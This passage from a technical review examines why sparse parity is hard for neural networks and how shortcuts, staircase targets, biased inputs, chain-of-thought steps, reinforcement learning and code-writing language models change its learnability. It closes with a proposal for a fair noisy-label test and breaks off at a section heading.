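Paren's experiments avoid this difficulty because the more predictive cue is also the best rule for the training data. In the simplest version, the strings contained two parities. One was over a block of 8 bits and predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. The other was over a block of 6 to 12 bits and was correct 50% to 100% of the time.

With at least 80,000 training examples, both MLPs and transformers learned to use the more predictive parity in every setting, even when it was the longer one. The transformers had 1.25 training steps per example and the MLPs had 10,000 steps. With less data, transformers tended to be slightly better at learning the 8-bit parity when the other parity was unreliable, and MLPs slightly better at learning a long parity that was highly predictive.

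When Paren limited training to 10,000 steps, the transformers learned neither parity once the data set was large enough. A network that had learned only the easier parity would have been right about 85% of the time. The failure is the same slowdown that Paren saw with a single parity, so it isn't evidence that transformers prefer shortcuts.

### One reliable parity against five weak ones

The next experiment included five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, and one harder parity that was always right. The easy cues had blocks of 2, 4 or 6 bits. In a 2-bit block, only one bit is relevant, so the cue is that bit's value. The cues' errors are independent, so their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. Training lasted 100,000 steps.

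With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network reached about 99.9% training accuracy but often failed to use the reliable parity. A vote of the weak cues can't reach that accuracy, so the networks must have memorised the examples that the vote gets wrong. Both had learned a parity in a block of 16 bits when it appeared alone, with the same number of examples and a tenth of the steps.

Each added cue also puts more random bits in the string, which makes the relevant ones harder to find. The networks may have missed the rule for that reason, rather than because easy cues were available. The next table counts the ways to choose the reliable parity's relevant bits from all the random bits in the string.

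| Block of each weak cue | Longest reliable block before both networks struggled | Possible sets | Next longer block, where they struggled | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 12 bits, 6 relevant | 74,613 | 14 bits, 7 relevant | 346,104 |
| 4 bits | 8 bits, 4 relevant | 20,475 | 10 bits, 5 relevant | 142,506 |
| 6 bits | 8 bits, 4 relevant | 73,815 | 10 bits, 5 relevant | 658,008 |

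The networks handled up to about 75,000 possible sets and struggled from about 140,000, so the size of the search alone could explain where they failed. The number of sets is only a rough measure of difficulty, since it doesn't account for how the gradient depends on the number of relevant bits. A control in which the weak cues are right 50% of the time would show whether the shortcut contributed to the failures, because it would keep the extra bits but remove the shortcut.

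With fresh examples at every step, the networks could not memorise the data. The MLPs improved in every case, but the transformers often did worse than with 8,000 examples and failed to learn the reliable parity when its block was long. Paren attributes this to a strong preference for simple functions, which leaves transformers struggling to learn anything when no simple function predicts the labels well. But that preference should have led them to the weak cues, which offered 68.3% accuracy, and the transformers that learned nothing did not take that shortcut.

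### Five parities in a hierarchy

In the last experiment, Paren removed the benefit of voting. The strings contained five parities, each longer and more reliable than the one before. Whenever a shorter parity was right, all the longer ones were too. One tenth of the examples could be classified only with the longest parity, another tenth only with one of the two longest, and so on. A majority vote of all five would be right 80% of the time, less often than the fourth parity alone.

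| Block | Relevant bits | Predictivity | Possible sets among all 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2 | 60% | 780 |
| 6 bits | 3 | 70% | 9,880 |
| 8 bits | 4 | 80% | 91,390 |
| 10 bits | 5 | 90% | 658,008 |
| 12 bits | 6 | 100% | 3,838,380 |

No network came close to 100% accuracy on new strings, even though these came from the same distribution as the training set. With 8,000 training examples, a small transformer did best, at nearly 78%, while almost all the MLPs memorised their training data and generalised poorly. With more data, the MLPs did better than the transformers, which never fitted their training sets completely. Some transformers even had lower training accuracy with more data, despite more training steps.

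A network that mostly follows the 8-bit parity should score near 78%. That score could also come from a mixture of partly learned cues, or from averaging runs that ended differently. Paren didn't test which bits the outputs depended on, so it's unclear from the accuracy which of these happened.

Paren concludes that the preference that protects transformers from memorising noise also makes them poorly suited to complex rules when shortcuts are present, and that they often fail to minimise the loss in those cases. The failure is real, but calling it a preference is doubtful, because a network that follows the 8-bit parity is wrong on a fifth of its training examples and the loss still pushes it to change. By the factor 4α(1−α), a cue that is right 80% of the time would reduce the gradient towards the full rule by only about a third, and one that is right 90% of the time by about two thirds,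 which would slow the search for the longest parity without stopping it. The search is also much larger because the six relevant bits are now hidden among 40, rather than in a lone 12-bit block, which Paren's transformers learned reliably when their training steps grew with the data.

Longer runs could show whether the shorter parities only delay learning or create a lasting preference for the shortcut. If the transformers eventually found the 12-bit parity, the shorter parities would only have delayed them. If they stayed at 80% or 90% long after transformers trained on the same strings with uninformative shorter blocks had found it, that would be evidence of settling for a shortcut. Paren ran neither comparison, and it describes the results for networks that didn't fit their training data as findings about training speed under the budgets used.

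## What extra information makes the hidden bits easy to learn?

Sparse parity is hard because finding only part of S does not improve a learner's predictions. Any information that lets the learner detect part of S separately reduces the search. The table shows by how much for n = 100 and k = 4.

| What the learner can confirm separately | Candidates to test |
|---|---|
| Only all four bits together | 3,921,225 |
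| One pair, then the other | 4,950 + 4,753 = 9,703 |
| One bit at a time | 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 |

Researchers have made the hidden bits easier to learn by changing the target or the input strings, and by adding written intermediate steps. Each method supplies information that plain sparse parity lacks, so the source of that information matters.

### Targets with easier terms

The hidden bits are easier to find when the target also includes terms that depend on fewer of them. With the bits written as ±1, the targets x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three bits, but only the second correlates with x₁, so a learner can find position 1 by testing each of the 100 bits. It can then find position 2 by testing the 99 pairs that include position 1, and position 3 by testing the 98 triples that include both known positions. This takes 297 tests, compared with 161,700 for the parity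 alone.

Gradient descent can follow the same path. At the start of training, a term with k bits gives the relevant weights a gradient of order n^(−(k−1)/2), the same order as the Fourier gap. For n = 100, this is about 1 for x₁, 0.1 for x₁x₂ and 0.01 for x₁x₂x₃, so the network learns x₁ first. Once its output depends on x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a strong gradient towards x₂, and the network then learns x₃ in the same way.

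Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, identified the functions for which this works. A function has the property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has it, because every bit also appears alone. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because its last term adds two new bits. They proved that a very wide two-layer network can learn a fixed function from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has this property, and that it can learn all functions with the property except a negligible set with special coefficients. Their setting allows random noise in the labels. The easier terms don't help methods that fit a linear model to fixed features, which need at least on the order of n³ examples for both sums above.

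Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended their idea to larger jumps in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They define the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. They conjecture that an ordinary network trained on one new example per step needs about n steps for a leap of 1, and about n^(L−1) steps for a larger leap L. Each step computes a gradient for at least n weights, so the total time for leaps of two or more is about n^L. For a plain k-bit parity, this gives the familiar n^k.

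| Target | Leap | Steps at n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |

Adding the single term x₁x₂ to a four-bit parity would thus cut the number of steps by a factor of about 10,000.

For strings of bits this remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, where the layers are trained one after the other and the leaps grow during training. They also trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100-bit strings, with a target of four terms made of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The error fell in four stages, with a plateau before each new term. The last stage came after roughly n⁴ steps, or 100 million. By the conjecture, learning the parity of the same 14 bits alone would take about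 10²⁶ steps.

These counts assume that every training step uses new examples. If training reuses examples, Abbe and colleagues expect about n^(L/2) examples to be enough, which is 10,000 instead of a million for the four-bit parity.

Label noise shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and adds no lower-degree terms, so a noisy parity of k bits still has a leap of k. Reducing the leap requires adding the lower-degree terms of a staircase to the target.

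### Biased inputs

Parities are uncorrelated only when the bits are uniformly random. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network with one hidden layer that failed completely on a k-bit parity with uniform inputs. When each bit was 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same network reached a perfect solution.

In ±1 notation, a bit with this bias has an average of size 0.2. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit leaves the product of the other k−1 relevant bits, whose average has size 0.2^(k−1). Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives an average of size 0.2^(k+1). With k = 4 these sizes are 0.008 and 0.00032, so each relevant bit has its own small signal. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.25 million examples are enough to classify all 100 bits correctly as relevant or irrelevant with 99% probability. Going from 100 to 1,000 bits raises this only to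 1.56 million, although the number of possible four-bit subsets grows more than 10,000-fold.

The bias removes k from the exponent of n, but the signal still shrinks exponentially with k. For ten relevant bits out of 100, the same calculation gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ examples, so a bias of 0.6 is too weak to be useful in practice here. A stronger bias greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.75, the four-bit parity needs only about 8,400 examples.

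Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, changed the inputs in a different way. According to *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), they drew strings from a mixture of two distributions, chosen so that some hidden units are already good enough after the first gradient step. For example, suppose half of the strings are uniformly random and in the other half all the relevant bits are equal. If k is odd, the label in the second half equals each relevant bit, so over the whole mixture every relevant bit has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and this correlation doesn't shrink as k grows.

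An experimenter who can choose the inputs can bias all the bits equally without knowing S, but must know S to make the relevant bits agree with one another. In a mixture that includes inputs of the second kind, a learner could even find S without the labels, because only the relevant bits are correlated with one another.

### Easy strings first

A network trained only on biased strings may learn a rule that fails on uniform ones. If k = 4 and each bit is 0 with probability 0.95, most strings contain at most one relevant 1. The rule "the label is 1 if any relevant bit is 1" is then right 98.6% of the time, but on uniform strings it is right only 56% of the time. The network can learn from biased strings which bits are relevant, but it needs other strings to learn how they combine.

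A curriculum supplies both kinds in order. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) studies networks that train on several input distributions in turn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) cites their proof, and a related one, that training on the distributions in sequence can be much faster than training on a mixture. According to the related work, the order matters most when easy strings are rare. If they are common, training on the mixture may be faster, since the network gets enough useful signal anyway.

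### What a written step reveals

Intermediate results can give every relevant bit a strong signal even when the inputs are uniform. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of thought that adds the relevant bits one at a time, modulo 2. For the string 01010 and S = {1, 2, 4}, the relevant bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the chain is 0, 1, 0, and its last entry is the label.

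In ±1 notation, each entry equals the previous entry times one new bit. Multiplying consecutive entries therefore gives the new bit, so the learner only has to find the position that matches it. A wrong position matches by chance in half the examples. For n = 100 and k = 4, 16 clean examples are enough to identify all four positions with more than 99% probability.

Without the chain, 29 clean examples would be enough to identify S, so the steps only slightly reduce the data needed by a learner with unlimited computing time. They mainly shrink the search, from 3.9 million sets to at most 100 positions for each of four steps.

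Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn from such chains in a constant number of gradient steps, using about n examples (ignoring logarithmic factors). After training, its attention at each step of the chain falls almost entirely on the one new bit. They also show that without the chain, the same transformer needs a number of examples exponential in k, even though it can represent the parity.

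The second result, like Raz's theorem, assumes limited memory. It applies when the weights hold fewer than about nk bits in total and training makes a constant number of passes over the data. For n = 30 and k = 4 that is 120 bits, less than four 32-bit weights, so the result can't explain why transformers of ordinary size have trouble with such problems. The theorems also assume that k is between n/log⁵n and n/log⁴n. At n = 100 that whole range is below one bit, so the theorems describe behaviour on extremely long strings.

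In experiments with standard transformers, chains made a large difference at practical sizes. With n = 30, the number of examples needed without chains grew exponentially as k rose from 1 to 4, for networks with one to four layers and one to four heads, but it grew much more slowly with chains. With n = 100, a transformer with one layer and one head learned from chains for every k tested between 20 and 100, but couldn't learn a parity of even four bits within 10 million examples without them.

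Reusing the data partly compensated for the lack of chains. For n = 20 and k = 6, where new examples alone had not been enough, nearly all the transformers learned the parity in 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples. With chains, five passes were enough. As in Paren's experiments, more data could hurt. A four-layer transformer learned from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. In the successful run, the attention grew steadily more concentrated while the loss was still flat, much like the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues measured in MLPs.

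### Correct steps and self-generated steps

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) arrange the steps as a tree. The first level computes the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next level combines those results in pairs, and so on up to the label. With k = 4 relevant bits, the steps compute x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and their product. The network has one attention layer, which selects two positions, and a fixed function that multiplies the values at those positions.

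They first prove that, without the intermediate results, a learner that sees only approximate gradients of the final error can't learn a random parity in polynomially many steps when k is proportional to n. This holds if the training set is exponentially large and the errors in the gradients are as unhelpful as possible. The squared error then stays near 1, the same as for a network that always answers 0. The bound is weaker for training sets of polynomial size. With 64 bits and about 10²⁷ examples, it rules out success in fewer than about 64 gradient steps, ignoring constants.

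In the second result, the training loss includes the correct intermediate parities, and teacher forcing gives the network the correct earlier steps as input. The network can then learn any k-bit parity in a single gradient update from slightly more than n² examples. At each node of the tree, the gradient is of order 1/n² on the two correct positions and smaller everywhere else, so one large step moves nearly all the attention to the right pair. Wen and colleagues need only about n examples. This fits with their chain adding one bit per step while the tree has to find two, but the two proofs concern different networks.

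In the third result, the network generates its own steps during training, so an untrained early step spoils every later one. Kim and Suzuki prevent this with a filter that checks the network's outputs on additional unlabeled strings. If a step still gives nearly the same output for every string, the filter sets all later steps to zero so they don't affect training yet. Each update completes one level of the tree, so training takes log₂ k updates, or five for k = 32.

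Kim and Suzuki describe this filter as a check for self-consistency, but it only detects untrained steps and would miss a step where the network had learned the wrong pair. Although the network generates the steps itself, the training loss still compares each one with its correct value, so the network doesn't discover them on its own.

They also trained such transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with smaller steps than in the theorems. The results for k = 32 show how much depends on the details of the supervision:

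| Training | Result after 350 passes |
|---|---|
| Final label only | no progress |
| Correct values for every step, network generates its own inputs | steps improve at first, final answer stays at chance |
| The same, with the filter | learns the parity, one level after another |
| Correct values for every step, with teacher forcing | learns the parity |

The second row shows that correct values for the steps are not always enough. The final answer can't improve until all the earlier levels are right, and errors at the lower levels kept causing errors at the higher ones.

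### When worked examples are rare

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue strings of 50 bits, with intermediate steps in only some of the training examples. In a quarter of the examples, the continuation listed the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on up to all 50, and in the rest it was only the final parity. The label depends on every bit, so the network has to learn a procedure that is the same for every position rather than find a hidden subset.

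After 12.8 million examples, the transformer's answers were still no better than guessing. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the transformer generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% almost immediately, and the answers grew from one step to 50. Several reinforcement learning methods gave the same result, including ones that rewarded only a correct final answer.

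The network had learned the procedure before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers sampled answers at random according to the network's probabilities, it wrote out all the steps about a quarter of the time and was then right. Otherwise it gave a short answer and guessed. Overall it was right in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of cases. The chance accuracy came from greedy decoding, the usual way of testing, which always takes the most probable next token.

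Let p be the share of training examples with steps. A network that hasn't learned the full parity gives the first bit x₁ a probability of (1+p)/2 as the first token, because all the answers with steps begin with x₁ and half the answers without steps match it. If the first token is x₁, the answer continues with probability 2p/(1+p) and stops with probability (1−p)/(1+p). Continuing is more likely only if 2p is greater than 1−p, so p must exceed one third. At p = 0.25 the probabilities are 40% and 60%, so greedy decoding writes x₁ and stops. The transformers' accuracy changed sharply near this threshold.

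Reinforcement learning raises p, the share of long answers, past the threshold. Long answers are nearly always right and short ones are right half the time, so keeping only the correct answers doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. One round raises p from 0.25 to 0.4, which is enough. Starting from 0.05 takes four rounds, and starting from 0.001 takes nine. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simpler model made of linear predictors.

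The theorem assumes that the network has first learned the long answers, which takes longer when they are rare. At p = 0.05, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 steps of ordinary training and worked more often after 50,000. In a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, where a tenth of the examples included worked steps, the network never learned the long answers, and reinforcement learning then failed as well.

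The size of the steps also affects how quickly transformers learn. In another experiment with 15-bit strings, a tenth of the examples listed every parity and another tenth listed only every second one. A step that skips a parity adds two new bits, a leap of two. The transformers learned the full chains first and the shorter ones much later. When the researchers penalised long answers during reinforcement learning, the network switched to the shorter chains only if ordinary training had lasted long enough to teach them. Reinforcement learning with the penalty failed if it started too early.

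### Rewards for single steps and for final answers

Reinforcement learning looks far less capable in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a reward for the final answer alone gives almost no information about a randomly chosen parity. The proof uses the same argument that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used for ordinary gradients, and it assumes that the weights contain no information about the target before reinforcement learning begins. The transformers of Tsilivis and colleagues did not meet this assumption. They had already learned to compute the parity, so the reward only had to favour one kind of answer over another.

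Lyu and colleagues get a very different result when they reward each step separately. Their one-layer transformer, which uses the same kind of tree as Kim and Suzuki's, then learns all the steps in one update. For n = 100, a single update with a step size of 4 raises the attention on each correct position at the first level from 1% to 49%. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to match given solutions, the network learns only one level per update if it has to generate its own earlier steps.

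The speeds differ because the methods judge a step that follows a mistake differently. Suppose the network has written the wrong value for x₁x₂. The step reward depends on whether the next step correctly combines the values the network actually wrote, so the network can still learn that step. The supervised loss compares the next step with the true parity, which no longer follows from what the network wrote. With teacher forcing, the supervised method also learns all the levels at once. If the step rewards use the true values instead, reinforcement learning can also slow down to one level at a time. The speed therefore depends more on the feedback for each step than on the choice between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

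These theorems use exact average gradients and keep only their signs, so we can infer little from them about how many examples a network would need. The transformer's masks also restrict which positions each step can use. Lyu and colleagues leave imperfect rewards to future work.

Amani and colleagues used a method called AdaBack to train a network with rewards for final answers on a task where it starts with almost no correct answers. AdaBack gives the network the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. As the network improves on an example, AdaBack reveals less of that example's solution. If each of 16 steps succeeds half the time, a complete solution comes up about once in 65,536 attempts. Learning the steps one at a time, from last to first, takes 16 searches of about two attempts each.

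They tested this by training Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,024 examples of a chain of parities with 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its own choice and then the parity of that bit, the input bit and the previous parity. Fine-tuning on the solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model only the format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3, an earlier method that mixes solutions cut off at different points instead of adapting the cutoff to the model's progress, reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations.

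The freely chosen bits also help because the network can try both values after the same beginning and learn that the correct parity changes with them. That leaves a parity of two unknown bits instead of three. In plain sparse parity, the learner can't make this comparison because it can't choose its own strings.

AdaBack's advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems. On the GSM8K word problems, the 1B model scored 39.2% with AdaBack, 36.7% with fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and 41.5% with R3. AdaBack did not help models that could already solve nearly all their training problems.

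### Noisy steps

The learner still avoids the large search when the steps contain random errors. Suppose each entry in the chain is wrong with probability η, given the entry before it. The product of two neighbouring entries then has a correlation of 1−2η with the new bit. For n = 100, k = 4 and η = 0.1, the formula for testing every candidate gives about 130 examples to find all four positions with 99% probability. That requires about 53,000 multiplications and additions, compared with nearly a billion if the learner has only the noisy final labels. At η = 0.4, the learner still needs only about 2,100 examples with chains.

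The final entry is much less reliable than any single step because errors carry forward. After 50 steps at η = 0.1, its correlation with the true parity is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on chains with this kind of noise. At η = 0.1, ordinary training seemed to produce no correlation with the correct answer, but reinforcement learning could still reach high accuracy with a suitable method and sampling setting. They leave the explanation open, but a likely one is that each step on its own is still right 90% of the time, so the most probable next token follows the correct rule even though sampled chains accumulate errors.

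Noise on only the final answer had little effect. At η = 0.1 and p = 0.25, it lowers the accuracy of sampled answers from 62.5% to 60%, and the threshold stays at one third. In both experiments, the noise affected only the data for ordinary training, and the rewards were always correct.

Consistent mistakes in the chains are worse than random ones. If every chain uses position 7 where it should use position 4, the network learns the wrong set of positions, and more examples of the same kind reinforce the error. The final labels could reveal the mistake, but only if they don't come from the same faulty chains.

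### Who writes the steps

A correct step for a sparse parity contains information about S, so whoever writes the step must already know some of S. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the program that generates the data has access to all of S. Kim and Suzuki's training loss uses the correct value of every step, even when the network generates its own steps. Lyu and colleagues' step rewards require a grader who knows which positions belong together.

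With clean labels, someone who doesn't know S could find it by Gaussian elimination and write the chains in seconds. The intermediate steps then overcome a real limit of gradient descent, because they give the network the result of a fast method it would not have found by itself. With noisy labels and large n and k, no one knows a fast way to find S, so no one could write the chains quickly from the labels alone. They would have to do an equally long search before training.

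The tasks used by Tsilivis and colleagues and by Amani and colleagues avoid this problem because they have no hidden subset, so anyone who knows the rules can write correct steps for any string. The results show that a network can learn a long procedure from a few worked examples or from partly revealed solutions, but the tasks don't test whether it can find unknown positions.

A network that invents its own steps for a sparse parity, and is rewarded only for the final answer, still has to choose all the right positions at once. But a language model that can devise its own method, for example by writing a program that tests every subset, doesn't have to find S through its rewards.

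## What does the test say about large language models?

A large language model could solve a sparse parity in three ways. Training on labelled strings could adjust its weights until it computes the parity, as in most of the experiments so far. With its weights fixed, the model could read labelled strings in its prompt and directly predict the label of a new one, which researchers call in-context learning. Or it could reason about the examples, choose an algorithm, run it as code and return a program that computes the label. The n^k limit applies to weight updates that use only averages over the data, not to a model that runs Gaussian elimination on the examples in its prompt.

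### Predicting labels from examples in the prompt

A transformer needs earlier training before it can learn from its prompt. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained several kinds of network from scratch to learn this way. Each training sequence listed strings labeled by a new random function, and the network had to predict every label from the examples before it. Because the function kept changing, storing it in the weights was useless, and the network had to learn a general method for inferring it.

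Transformers learned such methods for simpler functions. They reached 100% accuracy on conjunctions, where the label is 1 if certain bits all have the required values, and 91.5% on majority votes. They stayed at or near chance on parities. After 139 examples, they predicted the parity of two bits out of ten with 53.7% accuracy and the parity of three bits out of 20 with 49.1%. LSTMs and three newer architectures did no better.

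The prompts contained more than enough information to identify the parity. Thirteen clean examples are enough to identify the right pair of bits out of 45 with 99% probability, and an MLP trained by gradient descent on 140 examples learned the two-bit parity perfectly. Copying the label of the most similar earlier string was right 81.7% of the time, because flipping one of ten bits changes a two-bit parity only one time in five. The transformers learned this copying rule perfectly in a separate task where the labels followed it. A transformer could therefore have scored about 80% on the two-bit parity, but transformers trained on parities did not learn even this rule.

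The transformers did succeed on sparse parities when each prompt began with a teaching sequence, the shortest list of examples that identifies the function. A k-bit parity takes k examples. For instance, k strings labeled 1, each with a single 1 in a different position, identify the k relevant positions. The network then only has to read those positions from the prompt and compute their parity, without searching for them.

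*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) repeated the two-bit test with larger transformers, which still did no better than guessing with up to 24 layers and a million training steps. Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence in order and updates a memory of fixed size, solved the task with only two layers. The paper doesn't establish why, but it suggests that sequential processing helps with parity. This can't be the whole explanation, because LSTMs also read in order and failed in the 2023 experiments. Another suggestion is that Mamba benefits from a short convolution, which mixes each token with the ones just before it. In these prompts, the convolution would combine each string with its label at the outset.

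Written steps helped transformers much more than size did. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on some parities and tested them on others. The steps, shown in every example in the prompt, gave the running parity of the relevant bits, one bit at a time. Without the steps, accuracy on new parities was only slightly above chance, however many parities the training included. With them, transformers trained on about 122 parities of 15-bit strings were more than 95% accurate on the others, for every k from 3 to 7. At k = 7, the training parities were fewer than 2% of the 6,435 possible.

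Each step adds one of n positions, so the transformer has to learn roughly n possibilities per step instead of C(n,k) combinations. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that an ideal learner with unlimited examples of each parity needs about n·ln(100kn) training parities. For n = 15 and k = 7, this is about 139 parities, close to the number the transformers needed.

The transformers still learned something narrower than a general search. With n = 10 and k = 3, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out of training every parity whose second position was 5. The transformer scored 45.6% on those parities, although position 5 had appeared at other steps of the chain during training. When they left out the parities that contained both 4 and 6, it scored 96.2% on them. The transformer could recombine steps from its training, but it couldn't use a position at a step where it had never appeared.

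### Programs written from 200 examples

Singhal and colleagues tested full-scale language models. They gave a model 100 labelled examples and asked for a Python program that predicts the label. They collected up to five programs, ran each on another 100 examples, kept the one with the fewest errors and tested it on 10,000 new strings. The model received no feedback between attempts, and its weights didn't change. The tasks included parities of 3 and 10 randomly chosen bits in strings of up to 100 bits, with no noise in the labels.

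They compared this method with training on the same 200 examples and with asking models for the labels directly. The table shows the percentage accuracy on new 100-bit strings. "Tools" means the model can run code.

| Method | 3 relevant bits | 10 relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (three networks with 1–2 billion weights) | 49.7–54.3 | 50.3–51.3 |
| Fine-tuning pretrained versions of the same networks | 50.7–51.0 | 50.4–50.7 |
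| GPT-5-Thinking predicts labels, no tools | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-5-Thinking predicts labels, with tools | 75 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro predicts labels, with tools | 50 | 45 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, no tools | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes programs, with tools | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro writes programs, with tools | 100 | 100 |

Without tools, GPT-5-Thinking wrote a correct program for the parity of all 100 bits, a rule it could guess, but not for the parity of three hidden bits. Tools alone weren't enough, since two automated machine learning agents that used GPT-5-Thinking with tools stayed at or below chance on both sparse parities. Such agents probably spend most of their effort training standard classifiers, which fail on this task. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote perfect programs but was at chance when it had to give the labels itself. GPT-5-Thinking's scores of 75% and 79% on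 direct prediction are what a model would get if it found the rule for about half of the test strings and guessed the rest.

Singhal and colleagues describe the language model as a prior that steers the search towards plausible programs. This description fits a task like recognising prime numbers, where a model can guess the rule and write it down, but not a random parity, where every set of ten positions is equally plausible. Five blind guesses among the 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets would almost certainly all be wrong. For five independent attempts to include a correct program with 95% probability, each must have at least a 45% chance of being right. The model must therefore have worked out S from the 100 examples before it wrote the program, using knowledge gained in pretraining of how to find it, and the validation step only confirmed the answer.

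### Clean labels and small training budgets

With clean labels, finding S is easy for a model that can run code. At n = 100, Gaussian elimination on the 100 examples in the prompt leaves two candidate sets on average, and a wrong candidate typically has about 50 positions, while S has ten. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. So the perfect scores show that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose a suitable method and apply it correctly, but they don't show that either model can avoid the search that noise makes necessary.

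Singhal and colleagues motivate their method with a standard generalisation bound for learners that pick a short program consistent with the data. For the ten-bit parity, the figures they report imply a program of about 100 characters. With 100,000 examples, the bound then guarantees an error below about 0.5%, but with 200 it guarantees nothing, because there are far too many programs of that length. The 200 examples are enough if the learner assumes that the rule is a ten-bit parity, because it then needs only 44 more bits of information, and 51 clean examples identify S with 99% probability.

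The networks trained from scratch had little chance with so few examples. In 2022 experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, transformers needed more than 1,000 examples to learn a four-bit parity on 40 bits. With suitable training, over 75 of 100 runs on that problem generalised well in fewer than 20,000 steps. A three-bit parity on 100 bits has less than twice as many candidate sets, so a well-tuned network could probably learn it from a few thousand examples. The failure in the table shows that gradient descent needs much more data than elimination, but not that it cannot learn three-bit parities.

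Singhal and colleagues also trained a 75-million-parameter transformer on 100,000 examples of the ten-bit parity. At every string length from 20 to 100 bits, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 49.2% to 53.9% on randomly drawn test strings. The highest test score, at 20 bits, is about what memorisation alone would produce. Only about a million 20-bit strings exist, so roughly 9% of the test strings would also be in the training set. A network that memorised the training set and guessed on all other strings would score about 54.5%.

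This is stronger evidence than the runs with 200 examples, because 100,000 examples are about 2,000 times as many as an ideal learner needs at 100 bits. It's also what theory predicts, since the rule of n^(k−1) examples for a single ReLU unit gives about 10¹⁸ for a ten-bit parity on 100 bits. Longer training might have changed the result for the shortest strings. At n = 20 there are 184,756 possible sets, about five times as many as in the six-bit problem that Wen and colleagues' transformers learned after 1,000 passes over 10,000 examples.

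The methods also differ in model size. The networks that Singhal and colleagues trained or fine-tuned had at most 1.7 billion weights, while the models that wrote the successful programs were much larger. The cleanest comparison is therefore between GPT-5-Thinking with and without tools, because only access to tools changes. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both older than the strongest current models, so their scores without tools may underestimate what a model can now do by reasoning alone.

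### What a fair noisy test would need

Adding label noise would make the test harder, but only some noisy instances would test more than the ability to do elimination. The number of examples in the table comes from the formula for testing every subset, with the chance of failure set to 1%.

| n | k | η | Sufficient examples | How a program could find S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1 | about 210 | test 161,700 subsets, almost instantly |
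| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | about 440 | repeat elimination about 130,000 times, in seconds or minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4 | about 7,000 | test 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets, in about five hours at a billion a second |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | about 11,700 | no practical method known |

The two instances with 10% noise mainly test whether a model can detect the noise and use a standard remedy. At 40% noise and n = 100, repeated elimination is infeasible, so the model has to rule it out, write an efficient search and manage a long computation. Failure at n = 1,000 would not be evidence against the model, because no person or program could do better, but success would be a major discovery.

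The examples would have to be in a file that the model's code can read, since 7,000 strings of 100 bits contain 700,000 digits. The validation set would also have to be larger, because at η = 0.4 the correct program matches 60% of the noisy labels and a wrong parity matches about 50%. With 100 validation examples, a given wrong parity would do at least as well as the right one about one time in twelve. Final scores should come from strings with noiseless labels, and S should be random and new for each run.

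A fair comparison would also have to count the computation each method uses. A model that runs code for five hours has done a search of the size that theory predicts, whatever its reasoning looked like beforehand. Networks trained by gradient descent should get enough examples and steps to succeed on smaller parities, such as four bits out of 40, so that a failure on larger ones is informative. Runs with random labels would show whether the model reports a hidden set when none exists.

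### Whether real data resemble parity

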